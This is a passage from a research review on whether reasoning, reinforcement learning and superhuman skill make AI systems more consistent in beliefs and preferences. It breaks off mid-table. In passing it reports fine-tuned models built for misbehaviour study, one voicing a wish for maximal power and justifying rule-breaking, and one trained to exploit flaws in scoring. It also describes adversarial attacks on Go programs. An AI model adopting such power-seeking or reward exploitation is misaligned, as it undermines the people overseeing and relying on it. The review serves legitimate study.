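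Consistency checks also depend on whether the errors that remain after reasoning still produce disagreement between answers. When the largest model failed on the original wording of a misconception question, its marks varied across wordings 41% of the time without reasoning and 50% with it. In the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, reasoning lowered this figure, from 63% to 31% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Reasoning therefore had no consistent effect on how well rewording exposes the remaining errors.

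### Gains and losses that cancel out

Rewording leaves the logic of a question alone. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, changed the logical form instead. They wrote 350 families of five questions each, such as this one about cats:

- Are cats mammals? (Yes.)
- Is it an accurate statement that cats are mammals? (Yes.)
- Would someone who denied that cats are mammals be wrong? (Yes.)
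- Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals? (Yes, because the two negations cancel.)
- The same question with a third negation. (No.)

A model passes a family only if it gets all five right, so the test measures accuracy as well as consistency. A model whose answers about cats were wrong but consistent with each other would fail.

GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the families both with reasoning off and with it set to high. Large changes offset each other in this total, and they are shown here as the number of families passed.

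| Kind of question | Families | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 25 | 47 |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 50 | 43 | 50 |
| Conditional fallacies | 50 | 42 | 49 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 50 | 46 | 10 |
| The other three kinds | 150 | 147 | 147 |
| Total | 350 | 303 | 303 |

Reasoning led to a gain of 36 families on negation, propositional logic and conditionals, and a loss of 36 on quantifiers. The losses came from excessive caution. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 chose "Cannot be determined" over "Yes" or "No" for 119 of the 250 quantifier questions. All 119 answers were wrong, and they were its only mistakes on these questions.

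GPT-5.4 was inconsistent here as well as wrong. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 original quantifier questions and to 38 of their double negations, so it must have answered at least 14 pairs of equivalent questions differently. Without the quantifier families, reasoning would have raised its score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

The smaller GPT-5.4-mini improved from 60.3% to 85.4%, although it also got worse at rewritten quantifier questions. Telling it to think step by step raised its score by only 1.4 points. These results support the idea that reasoning helps a model derive matching answers from the same premises, but they also show that reasoning can introduce a bias that affects some wordings more than others.

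### Right once and right every time

A model can become more accurate without becoming much more reliable. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested this with 100 brainteasers. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to choose between walking and sailing there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to get to the dock. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the reported totals imply three.

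With extended thinking, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.0%, but the share of questions it got right in every run rose only from 63% to 64%, a difference of one question. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3 points on both measures, reaching 80.3% and 74%. Thinking helped both models recognize hints and sarcasm, but GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on simple physics and Opus lost 20 on questions about the scope of a word. Each category has five questions, so those losses amount to only four and three answers, respectively.

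*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found little change in the consistency of five recent models. Both with and without thinking mode, each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, which left almost no room for improvement.

Gema and colleagues found much larger effects by adding distractions to very easy questions. A typical question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with some irrelevant statements about probability added. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, about 70% of DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were correct, compared with 30% of its longest. The shortest and longest answers to the same question must therefore have disagreed at least 40% of the time.

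When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget instead, R1 did not show this decline. Claude Opus 4 declined under both methods, from nearly 100% to 85–90%, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. On logic puzzles, the models tended to work through the clues in order in their shortest answers, while in their longest they often tried every arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made. All these models date from 2025, and the researchers looked for tasks on which reasoning would do harm, so the results show the problem can occur but not how common it is.

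### What reasoning cannot supply

Reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) express this as a limit on information. For a given question,

*I*(correct answer; final answer) ≤ *I*(correct answer; trained model),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If nothing in the training data bears on a stranger's birthday, no amount of reasoning will give a model a better chance than about 1 in 365.

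In a test of 14 models on factual questions without access to outside sources, longer reasoning brought little or no consistent improvement in accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much and was right about as often. Wrong answers often became more common. On obscure facts, gpt-oss-20b's rate of wrong answers rose by about 25 percentage points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

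In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong. Repeating the question would expose this guess only if the model gave a different year the next time.

Longer reasoning helped when a model could look things up. On questions that required hard-to-find information, longer reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

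Filbry and colleagues found an even clearer benefit from reasoning when the problem defined the correct probabilities. They invented classes of proteins, with made-up names and random properties, and had models update their credences after each experiment. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but recent models that used reasoning calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. Models that could also run code came close to the right answer even when no exact formula existed. Real forecasting questions don't define these probabilities, so a model has to judge the starting probabilities and the weight of the evidence anew in each conversation.

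### Noticing a contradiction

Reasoning can remove contradictions more easily if a model recognizes them when both conflicting statements are in front of it. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 pairs of short stories. In one story, Mary orders a cheeseburger after ten years as a strict vegetarian. In its partner, she has never worried about her diet. Six models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

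The two reasoning models still had trouble telling coherent stories from incoherent ones. Qwen3-8B rated the coherent stories 6.17 on average and the incoherent ones 5.00. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning rated them 6.17 and 5.97. Llama 3.1 70B, which does not use a separate reasoning stage, separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Qwen3-8B also flagged problems that did not exist, such as a man who goes for walks also exercising before and after them.

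The contradictions did show up in the models' internal activity. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of story apart about 85% of the time using either reasoning model's activity at the end of the contradictory sentence, but only 60% to 63% of the time using its activity at the end of the story. So the reasoning may have started after much of the signal had faded or become harder to use.

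Both reasoning models have only 8 billion parameters, so models that are much stronger may do better. De Langis and colleagues also compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same model, so differences in training could explain the results.

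## Whether reinforcement learning and agent training select for coherent beliefs

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length and to work as agents. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching files or running code, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. In training, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the behaviour behind high scores becomes more likely. Unlike pretraining, which scores only how well a model predicts text, this training scores what the model does, so contradictory beliefs could lower its reward.

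### Two reasons to expect coherent agents

One argument is that an incoherent agent will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Suppose a travel-booking agent prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $5 to switch to a flight it prefers. Starting with a ticket for C, it pays $5 to switch to B, $5 to switch to A, and $5 to switch back to C. It now has the ticket it started with and is $15 poorer. Inconsistent credences can cause the same kind of loss through bets. The model that paid $70 and $50 for two tickets, only one of which could pay $100, was certain to lose at least $20. If such losses reduce an agent's reward, training should remove the inconsistency.

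The other argument is that a long task fails unless its steps fit together, even when there is no opponent. Suppose an agent is writing payroll software that relies in 20 places on whether the company records working hours in local time. If the agent has a 5% chance of assuming the wrong thing in each place, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. To finish half of such projects correctly, it must keep its error rate to 3.4% per place, or 0.35% if there are 200 places. Training on longer tasks should therefore favour agents that contradict themselves less.

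### A coherent run of an incoherent model

The first argument requires someone to offer the agent the right trades in the right order, and training tasks rarely include such a trader. An agent that learns to fix bugs or solve equations can keep circular preferences indefinitely if nobody exploits them. Even if someone did, the agent could learn to refuse any trade that returns it to a ticket it has already given up, which would end the losses but leave the preferences circular.

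The argument from long tasks is harder to dismiss, but it applies to the whole process that carries out a task, and the model is only one part of that process. The payroll agent could write "hours are in local time" in a notes file and read the file at every step, and all 20 places would then match. In a separate project for the same company, the same model might assume otherwise, and no reward would depend on whether the two projects agreed. Training on long tasks could therefore produce very coherent runs without making the model coherent across runs.

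People are a partial precedent. They become more capable by doing things like taking courses or earning money, which are mostly different from what they do to sort out their conflicting aims, and people with limited time have to choose between the two. But capable people are usually consistent when they pursue a well-defined goal, as we would expect from the argument from tasks.

As tasks grow, training may also select for consistency across a model's separate runs, as well as within each run. If 50 copies of a model work on one project in separate conversations, they have to agree about any fact that nobody has written down. A reward for the finished project would then put some pressure on the model to answer consistently across conversations. But that pressure would apply only to facts the project uses, and an agent can pursue a single goal well while holding contradictory beliefs about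 everything else.

### Scoring one answer at a time

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing, since a wrong guess costs nothing. The paper also describes a reward that has the model state its confidence *q* and subtracts a penalty when the confidence turns out to be wrong:

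reward = correct − *S*(*q*, correct),

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and *S* is the penalty. Suppose *S* is squared error and the model has a 30% chance of being right. Stating 0.3 earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.30 − 0.57 = −0.27. Since squared error is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by stating its true credence, and very accurate credences have to be nearly coherent. The reward still contains no term that compares answers to related questions.

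Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its probabilities worse. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which answers people choose in opinion surveys. Standard methods score each prediction against one person's choice, so a reward for exact matches favours the most common answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, training on exact matches increased the distance between predicted and actual answers from 0.060 to 0.182, where 0 is a perfect match.

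The most common answers to related questions may not be coherent with one another. A reward for exact matches would train a model to give the contradictory answers in Goldstein's example of the three groups of authors.

The researchers' own method has the model list the views that people might hold, estimate how common each is, and predict how people who hold it would answer. During training, Bayes' rule determines how much each observed choice counts towards each view. This cut the distance to 0.020. The method can distinguish a painting that makes half its viewers content and half sad from one that leaves every viewer torn between the two. However, these views belong to the people whose choices the model predicts, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model's own credences agree with one another.

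### Rewarding beliefs, decisions or both

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether rewarding one kind of output improves another. They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks for which they could calculate the true probability. The tasks were to predict an outcome from a table of 300 earlier cases, severe hail from a description of the weather, and a respiratory infection from a doctor's notes. The model also had to choose an action, such as whether to issue a hail warning, given stated costs.

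A model can make the right decision and still contradict its own stated belief. Suppose the true chance of hail is 40%, and the model loses 3 points for a false alarm and 7 for a missed storm. It loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average if it warns and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 if it stays silent, so it should warn. If it states a 20% chance, that probability implies staying silent, which would lose it 1 more point on average than warning. If it warns anyway, a reward based only on decisions doesn't penalize it for the inaccurate belief or the contradiction.

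Sun and colleagues compared four rewards. One scored only stated probabilities, and another only decisions. A mixed reward scored probabilities on half of the training examples and decisions on the other half. With the sequential reward, the model stated a probability and then made a decision in the same conversation, and the reward for the decision depended on whether the decision matched the probability.

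The table shows how training changed the share of decisions that matched the probability the model stated in a separate conversation. Changes are in percentage points, with an uncertainty of 2 to 5 points either way.

| Reward | Table of cases | Hail | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | +9.5 | −16.4 | −3.8 |
| Decisions only | +6.3 | −11.9 | +17.7 |
| Mixed | +17.0 | −0.2 | +15.5 |
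| Sequential | +15.6 | −32.9 | −2.5 |

On the hail task, rewarding accurate probabilities made the model contradict itself more often, because its probabilities improved much more than its decisions did. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss, the loss due to inaccurate probabilities fell by 0.125, but the loss from the model's actual decisions fell by only 0.024. When the model decided in the same conversation, where it could see the probability it had given, the loss from its decisions fell by 0.111.

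The sequential reward reduced the loss from hail decisions by 0.122 within one conversation but by only 0.008 across separate conversations, where agreement dropped by a third of all decisions. The model had learned to use a probability in its context, which did not improve decisions it made without one. This is good evidence that training a model to be coherent within a context can fail to make it more coherent across contexts, or can make it less so.

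The same reward raised agreement on the table of cases, so the outcome depends on the task. This is possibly because a model can work out the probability afresh from the table in each conversation, whereas the hail task relies on knowledge about weather that the model has to learn during training.

The gains transferred to new decisions of the same kind. On the table of cases, training with four cost settings also helped with five others. On the infection task, the benefits of the mixed and decisions-only rewards persisted when the researchers added the option to defer. Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly the same pattern as Qwen. But both models are small, and the study compared each probability only with decisions about the same event, not with probabilities for related events.

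Sun and colleagues also tested larger models in a way that bears on the argument from sure losses. They asked for nine separate decisions about each case, changing the payoffs so that acting required a higher probability each time. A model with one steady credence should switch from acting to not acting at most once. On the hardest version, GPT-5.5 passed every time with medium reasoning and 84% of the time without reasoning. Llama 4 Scout with reasoning passed 56% of the time, and Qwen 3.6 without reasoning passed 45% of the time. The stronger systems would therefore be hard to exploit on these questions, although the researchers had not trained them for the test.

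### Agents that guess against their own beliefs

An agent can also contradict its stated belief within a single step. In one task from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a red cylinder is under one of four cups and the agent lifts them one at a time. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the agent may write that cups 2 and 4 are both possible, then answer "cup 4". Three vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) answered prematurely like this on 3% to 68% of the turns on which the evidence was insufficient and their own note still listed several answers.

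Rewarding the final answer should discourage such guesses on average, because a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup settles the question after a short delay. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and a careful search that ends in a mistake gets none, so the reward doesn't reliably show which steps were sensible. In practice, training on final answers lowered the models' average accuracy.

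Sin and colleagues instead had the simulator calculate exact probabilities after every step, and rewarded each action according to whether the evidence supported it. Answering "cup 4" too early scored −7.42 whether or not the cylinder was there, while lifting another cup scored close to zero. Training this way improved accuracy by an average of 17.1% over the untrained models, and the trained agents made guesses that contradicted their own notes on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the relevant turns.

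The reward did not depend on the notes, so the agreement between belief and action was a by-product of rewarding well-supported actions. This is the best evidence here for the argument from tasks, but it has two limits. First, the notes did not become consistently more exact, so the agents got better at acting on their beliefs without clearly improving the beliefs. Second, each note sits in the same context as the action that follows it, so the experiment never required two separate runs to agree. The method also needs a simulator that knows all the probabilities, which most real tasks lack.

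### Making agreement the target

Developers can reward coherence directly instead of waiting for it to emerge. *KnowRL* (2025) has a model judge several times, independently, whether it can do a task, and uses the share of judgments that match the majority as the reward. If six of eight judgments are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. *Self-CTRL* (2026) samples a model's behaviour and its explanation of that behaviour separately and rewards agreement between them. The developer can let training change the behaviour, the explanation or both.

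Both methods add a term that compares answers from separate contexts, which the pretraining loss lacks. Neither guarantees accuracy. The *KnowRL* reward alone would give the maximum score to a model that called every task feasible. But the methods mean that future models may be more coherent because developers trained them to be, rather than because capability requires it.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, expect this kind of training and the demands of longer tasks to give models more coherent goals and personas. They acknowledge that current models' personas still drift over long sessions. Their prediction is about character and goals, and a model with a steady character can still give contradictory credences.

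Selecting answers that fit together can sometimes improve accuracy too. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to all of them together. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer 100 school maths problems, then repeatedly redo some of them while seeing its other answers, without being told which were right. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so some of the gain was lost in later rounds.

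Qiu and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models after different kinds of training: base models, chat models, and models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used each model to measure the coherence of texts by eight other systems, then checked whether the systems with more coherent texts also had higher ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on answers. As the measuring models got larger, the agreement between coherence and ratings improved most for base models, then for reasoning models, and least for chat models. The researchers suggest that chat training weakens the link between coherence and accuracy, and that reasoning training partly restores it.

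The experiment measured how well the three kinds of model scored other systems' writing, so its results don't rank the models by coherence. A model could score writing well and still contradict itself. The evidence is also limited, since each correlation is based on eight systems and user votes are only a rough proxy for truth.

### Consistent preferences

The argument about the flights concerns preferences, and there is more evidence on those than on how agent training affects beliefs. A system could have circular preferences without holding any false beliefs, and it could rank every outcome consistently while its credences in those outcomes added up to 120%.

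Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a value so that a model prefers outcomes with higher values. Their version gives outcome *x* an average value *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ², and predicts that

*P*(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

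where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The function fitted larger models better. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% in the largest, whereas random choices would produce them 25% of the time. A trader would find few opportunities to exploit such a model.

A model can rank outcomes consistently for shallow reasons, though. One that always chose the longer description would have no circular preferences either. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses a harder test, in which a model that would rather save 10 whales than build a library should also rather save 20. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

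When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time, but they passed only 59.5% of the comparisons with other outcomes. Individual models' pass rates ranged from 10% to 80%. In the GPT-5.4 family, the pass rate did not rise steadily with size.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
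| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three of these models, but it lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The pass rate is an imperfect measure. One small dip counts as a failure, even though the choices generally followed a rising pattern closely. A model can also pass without responding to the improvements, because a flat trend counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the lowest share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend, 58%.

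The same problem affects apparently strong evidence about post-training. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of comparisons, while the post-trained version with reasoning off passed 79.5%. Much of this difference could come from the method. Ajayi and colleagues read the base model's preferences from its token probabilities, which show even tiny dips, and its choices followed a rising pattern about as closely as any model's.

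The results of the two studies are compatible. Most pairs drawn from 500 varied outcomes differ a lot in appeal, so a rough ranking is enough to avoid circular preferences. Making a small improvement to one outcome tests whether the ranking is also consistent for small differences.

### How narrow training damages coherence

The experiments so far mostly test whether training can create coherence. The main experiment by Graham and colleagues shows that training can also destroy coherence. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the results are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

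On their 175 questions, the 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 equally common positions per question. The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples. Other researchers had designed most of these sets to produce misbehaving models for study. The fine-tuned versions averaged 0.10 to 0.85 nats more. The version that learned to write insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 positions per question.

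When asked 20 times who it was, that model gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same one. Another version had learned harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It sometimes claimed to be Hitler, as the designers of the training data had reported, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in any context, rather than to believe it was him.

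Loss of ability explains at most some of this. The model trained on insecure code fell from 94% to 78% on school maths, and one trained to exploit flaws in how people score its work fell to 74%. These two were also the most contradictory. But the model trained on the Hitler data scored 95% and still contradicted itself much more than GPT-4.1 did. A system can therefore keep its measured ability and lose much of its coherence, which counts against the idea that ability guarantees coherence. However, the maths test is easy for such models, so it could miss subtler damage.

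Graham and colleagues suspect that habits from the original training persist alongside the new ones. The model trained on insecure code wrote in one answer that it wanted as much power as possible, and in another that breaking rules was sometimes necessary to do good. On this account, the second answer reflects the model's earlier training to be harmless, which leads it to make excuses for its new behaviour.

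Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the entropy of three of the models by between 0.16 and 0.33 nats, but their entropy remained well above that of ordinary models. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data worked better, returning two models trained on politically slanted economics answers to the level of GPT-4.1. The researchers ran only a few trials and did not try the mixture on the most contradictory models. If the result holds more widely, the breadth of a model's training affects its coherence as well as its ability, and reinforcement learning on a narrow range of tasks might also make a model less coherent.

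## Inconsistency in superhuman game-playing systems

Reinforcement learning has produced systems that play chess and Go far better than any person. These systems offer direct evidence, at least in one narrow domain, on whether superhuman skill removes contradictions. Consistency checks are easy to design for these systems because the rules of a game guarantee that some positions have equal value.

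### Four rules for a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela's neural network estimates the value of a position, and a search through possible continuations improves the estimate. The final evaluation runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers let Leela examine 400 positions, or nodes, per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. They checked four rules:

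- Turned boards: if there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the value.
- Swapped colours: if White and Black exchange positions, the value for the player to move stays the same.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, making it does not change the value.
- Recommended moves: making the move that the engine considers best should hardly change the value.

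For the last three rules, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so for turned boards they generated 200,000 random positions in which each side had the same four pieces. The table shows how often two evaluations that should match differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
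|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boards | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. Differences that large occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions, or 0.09%. In the worst examples the researchers show, turning the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate for Black was 0%.

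The rates for different rules are not directly comparable. For turned boards, the researchers recorded the largest difference among several versions of each position, which raises the rate. A change in score after a recommended move may come partly from searching one move further ahead, which is more like gaining information than being inconsistent. Leela always scores a position from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours may make little difference to its network. If so, the low rate for that rule comes from the engine's design rather than its skill.

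### More search and more strength

Searching more makes Leela stronger, and it also made its evaluations more consistent. These are the results for recommended moves:

| Nodes searched | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

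Each doubling of the search cut the failures by a roughly constant factor. Extrapolating from the drop between 400 and 3,200 nodes, a tenfold reduction in differences above 0.1 would take about 18 times as much search. Contradictions between rotated boards seem to decline more slowly, since increasing the search from 400 to 1,600 nodes reduced the rate of differences above 0.1 only from 6.1% to 3.8%.

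Random sampling also misses many large contradictions that a targeted search can find. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest differences. With Leela at 1,600 nodes, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions examined in this search had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random positions.

Engines of equal strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, one that evaluated positions with a neural network and one that used an older formula written by experts. They adjusted how much each version searched until it scored about even against Leela. The network version needed 81,000 nodes and the formula version needed 4.1 million. They also tested the formula version with only 81,000 nodes, at which it would lose most of its games to the network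 version. The table shows how often evaluations differed by more than 0.25.

| Rule | Network, 81,000 nodes | Formula, 4.1 million nodes | Formula, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boards | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Recommended moves | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Forced moves | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Swapped colours | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

The first two versions were about equally strong, but the network broke three of the rules about three times as often as the formula did. The much weaker third version was about as consistent as the network on two rules and clearly worse on the other two. Playing strength therefore does not determine consistency, and the amount of search seems to matter more. (Stockfish reports more extreme values than Leela does, so the two engines' percentages are not comparable.)

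### Deeper search on realistic positions

*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that these contradictions can disappear. The researchers repeated an earlier study that found many contradictions in Stockfish when it looked ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). They got the same result, but noted that ten half-moves is a very shallow search for Stockfish and that many of the positions were random or came from puzzles.

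When Stockfish searched 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from online games, reflecting the board almost never changed its evaluation by more than about a third of a pawn. Stockfish also searched 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case it reached a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped. But on the earlier study's full mixture of positions, searching 20 half-moves ahead did not remove the contradictions, and those between positions with swapped colours became more common.

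Martin and colleagues traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. To save time, Stockfish skips lines of play that seem unable to beat the best one found so far. Reflecting the board changes the order in which it lists the legal moves, so it skips different lines. When they made it use matching orders for the original and reflected boards at a search depth of ten half-moves, 95% of the differences on random positions vanished, as did 64% of those on positions from real games. At 20 half-moves, matching the orders completely removed only 5% to 10% of the differences, though about half became small.

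Stockfish's developers call this contradictory behaviour a feature, because making the order symmetrical would slow the engine down without making it play noticeably better.

### Winning without consistent evaluations

An engine wins by choosing good moves, and its choice depends on how it ranks the available moves. Suppose it values the best move in a position at 0.8 and the next best at 0.5, but values the same two moves at 0.5 and 0.2 in the same position rotated. It chooses the same move both times, so the contradiction does not make it play worse.

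Training discourages such contradictions only indirectly. Engines like Leela follow the method of AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The network learns to predict who will win from each position, so training penalizes wrong values. But this penalty, like a language model's pretraining loss, has no term that compares a position with its rotation. If one of the two rarely occurs in the training games, its value can stay wrong. When a wrong value would affect a game, the search often corrects it before the engine moves.

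Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found that learning from self-play can also leave errors in much simpler games. They trained programs to play Connect Four, for which a solver can calculate the best moves. In 60 games against themselves, the programs chose a best move 78.5% of the time and never played a perfect game. Adding the solver's best moves to the training targets raised the figure to 84.9%, but they still played no perfect games. In Chomp, where players take turns removing parts of a grid and try to avoid the last square, the same change raised the share of best moves from 47% to 100% on a 10-by-11 board. These tests measure accuracy rather than consistency, but they suggest that self-play gives too weak a signal to correct some errors that more direct training can fix.

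### Blind spots in Go

Go programs fail a similar test. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to Go positions without changing who was winning. Adding two stones could make KataGo, a leading Go program, choose a losing move in 58% of the recorded games they tried. KataGo was simulating 50 continuations per move, and longer searches generally made such errors harder to induce. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they checked were obvious mistakes.

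In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. It won 97% of games against KataGo running with enough search to be far stronger than any human. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned this strategy and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

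During most of a typical losing game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. Until then, its evaluations were wrong but largely consistent from move to move, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. The losses are better evidence of blind spots than of contradictions. They show that a system can be superhuman on average and still misjudge a class of positions that amateurs handle easily.

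*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training a new opponent against each defended program. Each program searched about 65,000 positions per move.

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. A new opponent won 56% of games with a variant of the same attack.
- The researchers alternately trained KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds. The final attacker won 42% of games.
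- They trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. An adapted version of the original attacker won 78% of games.

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already seen, and they made new attacks harder to find. More search also helped. In *Beyond the Board*, the research organization FAR.AI reports that one attacker's win rate against a defended KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But the programs didn't learn the general lesson about rings, which people pick up easily. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent with the same blind spots.

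### From games to general beliefs

Consistency should be relatively easy to achieve in games, because they have one clear objective, every position has a definite value under perfect play, and the symmetries are exact. Developers can also make an engine's evaluations symmetric by design. For a chess position without pawns or castling, an engine could average its evaluations of all eight orientations of the board, and the result would be the same whichever orientation it started from. General beliefs have no such objective, and nobody can list every question that bears on a given belief. The fact that contradictions remain in superhuman engines therefore makes it less plausible that skill alone would remove them from language models.

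However, a language model may have learned that rotating a chess board without pawns leaves its value unchanged, and it could apply this rule while reasoning, which a chess engine cannot do. Language models are also trained on many subjects, which may expose conflicts that self-play never would.

Language models have done much worse than engines on this kind of test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate chess positions. When the researchers rotated boards without pawns, no model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the models often wrongly declared the rotated position illegal. On four other tests, including reflected boards and swapped colours, the more accurate models were also more consistent, except that the second most accurate model was more consistent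 than the most accurate. These models were not expert chess players, so their failures are weak evidence of what superhuman language models would do. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a slower men's 100-metre world record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only get faster.

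## Where the remaining inconsistencies are found

More capable systems usually contradict themselves less often, but a lower overall rate doesn't show where the remaining contradictions are. There are two main hypotheses. The uniform hypothesis is that greater capability reduces inconsistency by the same factor in every domain. The uneven hypothesis is that inconsistency falls quickly in easy domains and slowly in hard ones, so hard domains account for a growing share of what remains.

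### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions in two domains, one easy and one hard. It contradicts itself on 4% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The table shows two possible successors to this model.

| | Original model | Uneven improvement | Uniform improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
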